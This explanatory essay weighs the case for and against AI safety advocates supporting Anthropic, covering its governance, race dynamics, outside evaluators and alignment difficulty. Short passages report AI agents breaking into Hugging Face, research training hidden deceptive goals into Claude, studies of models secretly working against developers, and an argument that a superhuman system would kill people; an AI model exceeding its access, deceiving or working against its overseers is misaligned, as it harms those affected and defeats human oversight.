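# How the AI safety community judges Anthropic: the case for and against supporting it

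## Anthropic, the safety community and what support means

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It builds Claude, a family of large language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, code and carry out tasks). It competes with OpenAI and Google to build the most capable models, known as frontier models, and says that such models could threaten humanity. Many people who share that fear have joined Anthropic, invested in it or recommended it, but others who share it think the company has made the danger worse.

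### Founding and legal form

Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021. Financial Express, in *Anthropic IPO*, names them as Dario Amodei (now chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (now president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. All seven had worked at OpenAI, often in senior posts, and left in 2020, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

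Their stated reason, according to a 2023 Vox profile, was that they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the ground up. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) says more specifically that the group disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including how it released and commercialised its models. OpenAI declined to comment to Vox, so this account comes mostly from one side. It still matters because critics now hold Anthropic's own releases and revenue against the company.

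Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and the public purpose stated in its charter. Anthropic's stated purpose is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form protects directors more than it binds them. Stockholders have a weaker case against directors who hold back a profitable model on safety grounds, but the public has no vote to remove directors who release a model they should have held back. When Anthropic announced its remedy for this problem, it acknowledged that the form permits directors to balance these interests but does not make them accountable to anyone besides stockholders.

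The remedy is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which mainly gives it the power to elect and remove some of the directors. That power grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe a schedule of one director out of five, then two, then three. They are the outside lawyers who designed the arrangement, so their account is well informed and sympathetic. Anthropic announced that directors elected by the Trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. When the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, the Trust elected four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

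Anthropic's board chose the first trustees. Sitting trustees choose their successors for one-year terms after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Anthropic's general counsel told Vox that executives cannot veto the choice.

Several limits come with the design:

- The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive. As NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, it can only change the directors, who would then have to act.
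- A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe for an experimental structure, and the required supermajority rises as the Trust's power grows. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the lawyers' article gave the percentage.
- Trustees can ask for information, but the company can withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' confidentiality.
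- The company and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. Morley and colleagues mention no such right for the public.

Through a jointly owned company, Founder LLC, the founders also cast 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the directors the Trust does not choose. According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the Trust's hold on the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on that committee, so the Trust's control, which is meant to check management, has allowed management a say in nominations.

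Vox used the phrase "kill switch" for the hope behind the Trust. The Trust does have real formal power, but that power is slower and easier to undo than the phrase suggests. How the trustees would behave in a serious conflict with the founders depends on the people involved and can't be predicted from the charter.

### Who makes up the safety community

The safety community is a loose network of people whose main concern is catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. The community has no membership list or official view, so anyone who writes that "the safety community" supports or rejects Anthropic is generalising from part of it.

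One part of the AI safety community writes on forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, whose long posts and comment threads contain much of the argument about Anthropic. Another part works in non-profits such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has pursued mathematical approaches to making advanced AI safe, and the Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy. The community also includes funders such as Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which pays for work on AI risk and grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Other members are safety researchers at AI companies, including Anthropic.

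Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* divides the community differently, into "safetyists", who research and campaign, and effective altruists, who fund them. Its own examples don't fit this division well. It places Eliezer Yudkowsky among the effective altruists, though he co-founded MIRI, which does research. It also places Holden Karnofsky there, who founded Open Philanthropy but now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei.

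Ties like Karnofsky's are common enough to affect how one reads the debate. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson, then interim head of a foundation supporting effective altruist causes. Vox remarked that the list drew heavily on that movement. The Trust has since broadened, and recent additions include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Many of the people best placed to judge Anthropic have worked with it, funded it or have ties to it by marriage. They know more about the company than outsiders do, but also have more to lose if they judge it unfavourably.

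Not all of Anthropic's critics belong to the safety community. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, a well-known advocate of building AI faster, signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a November 2026 open letter against the company.

### The forms of support

"Supporting Anthropic" can mean at least six things, and arguments often slide from one to another.

Safety work at Anthropic is the form of support that the company's critics most readily accept. The usual argument for it is that it gives researchers access to frontier models. Kaplan told Vox that a shortage of experiments on these models holds back safety research. Vox also reported on one such project, in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, planned to build a version of Claude that hides a goal from its users and test whether standard training would remove the deception. Some forum writers who believe that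 Anthropic makes catastrophe more likely still have no strong objection to people doing this kind of work as its employees.

Those same writers object to capabilities work, which makes models more able rather than safer. The boundary is sometimes unclear, since training a model to follow its users' intentions makes it both better behaved and a better product. But a job that consists of making the next model stronger contributes directly to the race, and a person who takes it needs a reason to think that Anthropic's position at the frontier does good.

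Investing is a different kind of support, and its meaning has changed over time. An early investor gave Anthropic money and, perhaps more usefully, the approval of someone known to worry about AI risk. The investor can reply that venture capitalists would have supplied the money anyway, but that argument doesn't apply to the approval. Someone who buys a share on the Nasdaq today buys it from another shareholder, so Anthropic receives nothing.

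Grants move money in the other direction, from Anthropic, or from staff who have grown rich on its shares, to non-profits. Accepting a grant does not itself help to train a model. The worry is that it might later influence whether the non-profit publishes something its donors will dislike. The sums could be large, since The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity.

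Public endorsement gives the company a reputation that it can use with recruits, customers and legislators. Declining to criticise is the hardest form of support to interpret, because a person who stays silent may be content with Anthropic, indifferent to it, dependent on it or under contract. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses into severance agreements and backed off only after the public had criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. If that is right, an outsider can infer very little from the silence of some former employees in those years.

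Someone can accept one of these and refuse another. For example, a researcher could turn down a capabilities job at Anthropic, take a grant from one of its employees and sign a letter against the company without contradiction.

### Three questions

People who disagree about Anthropic are often answering different questions: whether it is better than its rivals, whether the world is better off because it exists, and whether its word can be trusted.

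The first compares companies that already exist. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson making this kind of comparison, saying that the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". That could be true even if no company's safeguards are good enough.

The second question is about net impact, which means comparing the world with Anthropic to the world that would have existed without it, counting both good and bad effects. A favourable answer to the first question does not settle this one. As an invented example, suppose that three careless companies would together have created a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that competition from a careful fourth company makes them all hurry, raising the total risk to 25%. The fourth company is the best of the four, but the world is worse off because it exists. If its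 safety methods instead spread to the other three and the total risk fell to 15%, the world would be better off, even though the company's internal standards were the same in both cases. The answer also depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, started a non-profit, or raised money from ordinary venture capitalists and cared less about safety.

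Trust is separate from both, because a company could keep every promise and still speed up a dangerous race, or break several and still be more careful than its competitors.

A researcher at a non-profit might answer yes to the first question because she thinks Anthropic tests its models more thoroughly than other companies do. She might still answer no to the second, because she thinks that one more strong competitor has shortened the time available for solving the hard problems, and that this does more harm than the testing does good. Her answer to the third might be "partly". She would trust Anthropic's published test results, because false ones would be risky to publish and outsiders can check some of them, but not its promises about how it will act under competitive pressure, because it has already withdrawn an important one. She might well advise a student to take a safety job there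 but warn the same student against a capabilities job.

### Timeline

- 2021: Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic. Its first investment documents already provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the forerunner of the Trust.
- July 2023: Anthropic releases Claude 2 to the general public. Only users whom the company approved had access to the first Claude.
- September 2023: Anthropic issues its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models grow more capable.
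- Autumn 2023: Anthropic announces the Long-Term Benefit Trust.
- November 2025: Microsoft agrees to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, as Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) reports.
- February 2026: A revised RSP drops the promise to pause development alone if safeguards are inadequate, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.
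- June 2026: Anthropic files confidentially for a stock market listing, Fortune (2026) reports.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns on the 8th and accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Dario Amodei and other chief executives call for a slowdown.
- 18 November 2026: The MisAnthropic Statement appears, with the support of the Center for AI Safety, whose release bears the title *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).
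- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares begin trading after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, as CBS News reports in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). It enters December as a listed company.

### Kinds of evidence

Theoretical argument comes first because it sets out the conditions under which a careful company at the frontier would lower or raise the risk, though it cannot establish which of those conditions holds. Written commitments, above all the RSP, record what Anthropic promised and when, and readers can compare successive versions directly.

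What Anthropic has released, spent and lobbied for is harder to fake than a promise. This conduct is most informative when it involves a sacrifice that a company with worse motives would not have made. Often, though, the cautious step is also the commercially useful one, so taking it reveals little about motive. Financial ties show who stands to gain from Anthropic's success and who would lose money by criticizing it, but they don't show that anybody has changed an opinion as a result.

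Testimony from people who joined, stayed or left describes decisions that outsiders never see, but these people chose their own position and may be bound by loyalty, shares or contracts. Polls and expert ratings count opinions beyond those of the most vocal people. Because there is no membership list to sample from, the results depend heavily on whom the pollster asked. Public statements show that named people signed a particular wording on a particular date, but seldom show which of the three questions each signatory had in mind.

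## The argument that a cautious company at the frontier lowers the risk

The most developed case for Anthropic accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic and concludes that careful people should help to build it. The company's main early statement of this view is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Dario Amodei has extended it in several essays. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, has written a version that concedes much more to the critics. The argument has five premises:

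1. Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Some important safety research needs frontier models.
3. A cautious company that succeeds commercially pushes its rivals to raise their standards.
4. Governments listen to a company at the frontier.
5. If one company is going to reach very powerful AI first, a more careful one is better.

The argument depends on the first premise, because if Anthropic could prevent the technology by staying out, that would be safer. The other premises describe separate benefits, so a supporter can give up one of them and keep the conclusion, as long as the remaining benefits outweigh the harm of adding another competitor.

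### Somebody will build it anyway

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compared AI progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. On this view, a company that doesn't build AI removes only its own contribution, and other companies continue without its influence. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI may leave it to authoritarian powers.

Carlsmith argues in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the whole case depends on this premise. He thinks that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, don't currently justify the risk of building it, and that the only viable justification is that someone else might build it instead. But he also points out that an enforced agreement that nobody builds superintelligence until the science is much better would, in principle, solve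 this problem. A company that treats the race as inevitable may neglect that solution, and each competitor can use the others as an excuse.

Carlsmith still doesn't think Anthropic should shut down alone. Some competitors intend to continue whatever anyone else does, so they wouldn't follow Anthropic if it withdrew. That is a good argument against stopping unilaterally, but not against campaigning for everyone to stop. Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a general pause both infeasible and undesirable, though he now wants governments and companies to slow development down. If they can, powerful AI can at least be delayed. The remaining part of the premise, that no single company can prevent powerful AI by staying out, is plausible, but it leaves open how much sooner powerful AI arrives when one more company joins.

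### Safety research on frontier models

Anthropic gave four reasons in 2023 for not limiting safety research to small models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to follow written principles partly from another model's feedback. Researchers also need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic added that access through a public interface would not be enough, because researchers who want to retrain a model or study its internal workings need the model itself.

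Vox noted that it can look self-serving for a company to conclude that safety research requires it to raise billions of dollars. The conclusion could still be true, but researchers who need frontier models could in principle get access to them without owning a company that competes to build them. Some safety research doesn't need frontier models at all. Anthropic itself planned to study deception by deliberately training it into small models, because training it into a highly capable model would be dangerous.

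The reply is that researchers who rely on another company for access have it only on that company's terms and for as long as it allows. OpenAI's 2026 terms for outside evaluators, described below, give this reply some support. Anthropic also argued that research alone was not enough, because someone has to build the results into real products quickly, so safety researchers should work where the products are made.

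The value of Anthropic's position in its early years is less clear. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He compared studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology in bacteria. If he is right, the main research benefit of being at the frontier in 2023 was that Anthropic would still be there when models became worth studying.

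### The race to the top

Amodei calls the effect on rivals the "race to the top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, its responsible practices attract talented people, and its rivals then copy those practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in that practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

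This mechanism is believable, but Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, so outsiders can't check his account. Andy Matuschak had complained in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the 2023 statement, that the company never explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. Amodei's account of recruitment partly explains this. Matuschak also complained that founders, funders and employees would all face strong incentives to go faster, which Amodei's account doesn't address.

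A more serious difficulty is that a successful company also pushes its rivals to build stronger models. Amodei admits that although the race to the top works better for the leading company, being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races and drawing others into both. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that the effect still works, less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. That makes the race to the top a better reason for being a serious competitor than for being first.

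Amodei answered, in a public reply to the safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Mowshowitz reprinted, that he has repeatedly learned from experience how much stronger the effect is from the frontier. He may be right, but the size of that difference matters a great deal, and his experience is the only evidence he offers for it.

### Whether rivals followed

Rivals have adopted several practices that Anthropic adopted first or promoted. The harder thing to establish is whether they would have done so anyway.

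**Safety frameworks.** Anthropic said in March 2023 that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and it issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei believes this was the first such policy and that Anthropic meant it as an example. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, which is consistent with Anthropic having set an example.

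But the non-profit now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also promoted policies of this type to the whole industry. Governments did too, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. Anthropic probably sped up the frameworks and influenced their content, but some would likely have appeared without it. And if rivals copy Anthropic when it tightens a policy, they may also copy it when it loosens one, as it did in February 2026.

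Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing, rather than judging it only by its answers. Anthropic has published a great deal of this research, and its rivals now use the approach. In November 2026, the research company Goodfire agreed to place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to monitor training runs and help fix unwanted behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

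But some of Anthropic's team had found interpretable components in image-recognition models before the company existed, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023, and they might have continued that work elsewhere. Rivals also have commercial reasons to adopt a method that helps them debug their models, so its spread is weak evidence that Anthropic changed their attitude to safety.

The joint exercise of August 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, is a clearer case for Anthropic's presence at the frontier. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Test Each Other's AI Models*, Claude models did well at putting higher-priority instructions first but worse than two OpenAI models at resisting "jailbreaks", attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Such an exercise needs at least two frontier companies willing to let a competitor find their faults, though a company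 other than Anthropic might also have agreed to it.

**Embedded evaluators.** In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a good idea and said OpenAI would do the same. His quick response looks like an example of the race to the top.

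Earlier events complicate this argument. Anthropic gave METR internal documents and interviews with key employees for a review in 2025. OpenAI hosted a small pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, before Amodei's essay, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Reuters also reported, in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

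The terms the two companies eventually offered differ a good deal. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Its agreement with Apollo Research, which is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, is among the more detailed.

| | OpenAI pilot, July–August 2026 | Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo Research, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
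| Outside staff | One from METR, one from Redwood Research | Six from METR | Six from Apollo, for four months |
| Contact with employees | Some technical staff | Much as with a colleague, except on customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Pre-approved staff; substantive talks with others must go through OpenAI |
| Publication | A broad summary; evaluators could not disclose OpenAI's redactions | No company veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; claims based on staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

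The first phase of METR's agreement with OpenAI covers a single large training run. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four organisations is responsible for checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Such checks were the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which the industry has no standard yet.

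OpenAI also had other reasons to act. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside researchers then spent six days on site investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI, in announcing the November agreements, linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which it had accepted independent assessments. The incident and the political pressure could explain most of what OpenAI has delivered so far. Anthropic's example better explains Altman's promise of employee-like access, which OpenAI has not yet kept.

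### The ear of governments

A company with a frontier model can tell officials what the model does before most outsiders have used it, and can show that a rule is workable by following it first. In June 2026, Amodei warned governments in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much faster than they were. The Decoder reports that he called for compulsory outside tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and automated AI research, with a government agency able to block or withdraw a model. His evidence included Anthropic's experience with its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had disrupted cybersecurity worldwide.

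The example is also awkward for this premise, because Anthropic got its evidence of danger by building the dangerous model. And a company that officials listen to can use its influence for its own ends. Some people in the safety community think that anyone who wants to restrain AI companies should work outside them, because the companies have strong incentives to resist. Carlsmith replies that companies can promote restraint too, by developing good ways to measure danger, sharing what they find and supporting regulation. But he thinks it plausible that he would push harder for regulation than Anthropic does. Access to government makes what Anthropic asks for matter more, so this premise supports the argument only to the extent that Anthropic lobbies for policies that lower the risk.

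### A more careful winner

Amodei thinks the danger of building AI varies with how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. If so, it matters which company is in the lead. Carlsmith compares the current AI landscape with and without Anthropic and feels worse about the one without it, though he warns that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

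He doubts that anyone is careful enough. He puts a double-digit percentage on the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future, and he thinks Anthropic could play an important part in that. He writes that no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky, or to have weaker AI systems quickly solve the problem of controlling stronger ones. If the careful company and the careless one would both fail, it hardly matters which builds superintelligence first. The post *What could be more topical on the EAF* goes further and urges people to treat Anthropic as a normal lab racing to build stronger models.

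A supporter can answer that a careful leader might decide not to finish the race. Carlsmith thinks a time could come when Anthropic should drop out, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on the company accepting crippling commercial costs. This seems to me the weakest point in the argument, because caution is likely to matter most when it would cost the company the most money.

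### Best available but insufficient

Mowshowitz holds that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". He credits Anthropic with bold stands, some of which hurt the company, and with a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. He thinks Anthropic can fix its faults if making AI safe mainly takes competence and real concern, but that things look grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that.

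Anthropic's 2023 statement similarly describes three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are nearly enough to make advanced AI safe, and the company's choices matter less. In the intermediate scenario, avoiding catastrophe is possible but takes a great deal of research, and Anthropic expected to contribute most by finding safe methods and spreading them. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can make very advanced AI safe, and the company's job would be to prove this and warn others. Anthropic cautioned that the pessimistic scenario might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so a good safety record with today's models is less reassuring than it sounds.

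Amodei has moved some way towards Mowshowitz's position. His September 2026 plan relies on coordination between companies and between governments, which Anthropic cannot bring about by setting an example. The two still disagree about how high Anthropic's standards are and whether it should be trying to lead.

### What depends on conduct

The five premises are about a cautious company, but they don't show that Anthropic is one. A reckless company could cite them too, and Carlsmith notes how easily "other people will build it anyway" becomes an excuse for wanting to take part.

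Applying the argument to Anthropic requires knowing whether its releases led rivals to hurry theirs, whether it has held a model back when the delay meant losing a lead, and whether it keeps a safeguard after competitors decline to match it. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and substantial parts of its lead at many points, which people can at least partly check against the record. He also says that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but nobody can check this unless the company reaches that conclusion.

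## The argument that Anthropic speeds up the race

A critic can accept that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals and still think it does harm. On this view, Anthropic makes dangerous AI arrive sooner and makes building such AI look respectable, while its extra care may achieve nothing if alignment is hard enough.

### One more strong competitor

A company with a six-month lead can hold a model back for testing and still release first. If another strong company cuts that lead to one month, the first company would lose first place by delaying as long. Every company then has a reason to finish sooner and test less, and investors can see from each impressive release what the next one could earn. Amodei has conceded part of this argument, saying that being ahead accelerates the field.

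Anthropic also uses its models to build their successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, the company states in its listing prospectus that every Claude model speeds up work on the next, and that Claude produced more than 90% of the code added at the company in September 2026. Anthropic had a reason to stress speed to investors, but misstating facts in a prospectus carries legal risk. The figures show how much work Claude does inside Anthropic, but not how much sooner OpenAI or Google will reach the same point.

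Remmelt Ellen, a member of the safety community who doubts that anyone can ever control advanced AI well enough, thinks Anthropic's founders began speeding up the race before they started the company. Dario Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT. Citing a book by the journalist Karen Hao, Ellen says Amodei argued for scaling up as fast as possible while delaying release, although some colleagues wanted smaller steps. Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, at a time when a training run on a few dozen chips was considered large. In January 2020, four of Anthropic's seven future founders published a paper on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. Ellen thinks the paper drew competitors' attention to scaling.

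The founders argued at the time that somebody else would soon have done the same. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still describes humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable". Ellen's history gives some reason to doubt that. After GPT-3 appeared, Google's head of AI research urged colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model, but the company's leaders declined. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers, and the large Chinese companies treated such models as one project among many. All of them changed course after ChatGPT. Ellen guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

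This is better evidence against inevitability than against Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nearly two years after Anthropic's founders had left, and the rush that followed would probably have happened without Anthropic. Ellen's guess is about OpenAI as a whole. Anthropic joined a race that Google and Microsoft were already in, so it probably moved the date by less than OpenAI did. How much less depends on what Anthropic has released and spent since.

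Defenders add that without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still be at the frontier. They doubt that those two companies alone would have worked as closely with the UK's AI Security Institute, or produced as much research on deliberately misaligned models. They also point to the very large sums that Anthropic's staff can now give to safety work. These benefits could outweigh some acceleration, so Anthropic could have sped up the race without doing net harm. But the donations exist only because the company succeeded commercially at the frontier, so anyone who counts them should also count whatever acceleration that success caused.

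### Talent and money

Ellen also blames the safety community for helping to supply Anthropic with staff and money. Prominent figures told engineers to apply, wealthy allies invested, and 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, kept recommending jobs at Anthropic after the company started selling its models.

The usual answer is that these people and this money are replaceable. An engineer who turns down Anthropic will probably go to OpenAI or Google, and somebody else will fill the job at Anthropic, so the frontier companies together lose almost nothing. That may be true of most recruits, but it is least true of those attracted by a safety reputation. Some of them would have refused to work for any other frontier company and would have gone to a university, a non-profit or a government office instead. Similarly, large technology companies that invested would have spent much of their money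 on AI anyway, but an early backer who feared catastrophe might not have.

Even people who join Anthropic to make AI safer may end up helping to speed up the race. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, who believes that organisations end up hastening advanced AI whatever their original goal was. Mikhail Samin, a persistent critic of Anthropic, makes a similar point by asking whether the company would leave the frontier if that were the only way to spend more than a quarter of its computing power on safety. He plainly expects that it would not.

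A supporter might agree with him and still defend the choice. If the most useful safety research needs the strongest models, a leading company that spends a tenth of its computing power on safety could achieve more than a smaller company that spends half. This defense works only if the research is good enough to justify being at the frontier, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

### Making the race look acceptable

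Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, has accused Anthropic of "tractability washing", which seems to mean making an unsolved danger look like a problem that competent people have under control. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that he made the charge in a debate with Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but complained that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

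Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to support a ban on superintelligence. She will want to know whether the people who understand the technology best think it is too dangerous to build. Anthropic's leaders tell her it could be catastrophic, but they are building it anyway. She may reasonably give more weight to their actions than to their warnings, and conclude that the danger is manageable.

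Anthropic's warnings are also easier to dismiss because it sells AI. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to gain control over regulation. Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say, but Sacks could hardly have made the same accusation against a scientist with no product to sell.

Miles gave a partial answer. He thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but wanted it to take a different approach to government, and he said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence at all. A frontier company that pressed this view on governments could use its reputation to oppose the race. Some Anthropic staff already speak bluntly. Evan Hubinger wrote in September 2026, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Such statements get more attention when they come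 from inside a leading company.

The legitimising effect is very hard to measure, because doing so means estimating what laws and protests there would have been without Anthropic. The effect on investors is probably small, since they were funding OpenAI before Anthropic existed. It could be much larger within the safety community, where people who might have campaigned against all frontier companies had one they could recommend.

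### If alignment is very hard

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. If they are right, Anthropic's higher standards are of little use.

Anthropic hopes that AI systems will do much of the work of making later systems safe. Samin argues that this won't work, because a system smarter than people would kill them instead of doing the research, and one that isn't smarter couldn't solve the problem.

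One reply is that there may be useful systems in between. A model might be very fast at running experiments, or better than people at finding errors in a proof, without being able to defeat the people who supervise it. Thousands of copies might then get through decades of ordinary research in a few months. Nobody knows how wide this range of useful but controllable systems is. One early sign is discouraging. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #194* in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on safety research tasks, so a model can evidently be strong in general without being strong at safety research.

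A company would also need time to use such a system. In a forum critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then stop and spend its lead on alignment research. Anthropic would then finish building superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive action that removes the danger from everyone else's AI. CA23 considers this one of the few complete plans anyone has offered, and thinks it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. But CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have to solve the hardest part of the alignment problem in weeks or let a rival overtake it.

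These arguments rest on a disagreement about how much people can learn from today's models. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* reconstructs the beliefs behind the company's strategy, including that aligning superintelligence is probably not that hard, that totalitarian regimes or rogue actors are fairly likely to misuse AI, and that quick experiments solve research problems better than elaborate planning. Someone who believes all this has good reason to stay at the frontier. MIRI's writers, by contrast, expect the decisive failures to appear only when a system is strong enough to win, a possibility that Anthropic's 2023 statement also allowed for.

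Scott Alexander, an influential blogger on AI risk, defends careful companies even though he supports a global pause. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarises him, a pause is the best plan but probably won't happen. Many of the futures in which humanity survives are therefore ones in which developers who care about alignment do their best without one. "SURA" is Alexander's name for the view that such developers should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He thinks it makes sense only on some combination of these assumptions:

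- alignment is close to hopeless, at least without a pause
- racing to build superintelligence is wrong in itself, whatever the consequences
- racing uses up valuable time
- resignations help to win public support for a pause

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is the one about futures without a pause, but replies that reasonable calls to stop would probably help in those futures too. He respects the view that alignment is close to hopeless without a pause but isn't fully convinced by it. He also says that building superintelligence could go badly even if developers solved alignment, a possibility that neither MIRI's argument nor the usual replies cover.

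### Handing power to AI systems

In November 2026, a public dispute began over "handoverism", the view that humanity will survive but entrust the direction of its future to AI. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, wrote that she had met this view often after moving to San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company, which she did not name, told her that he did not prefer this outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed. Teslo asked what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the venture capitalist Bill Gurley introduced the term to many more people on 16 November, three days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

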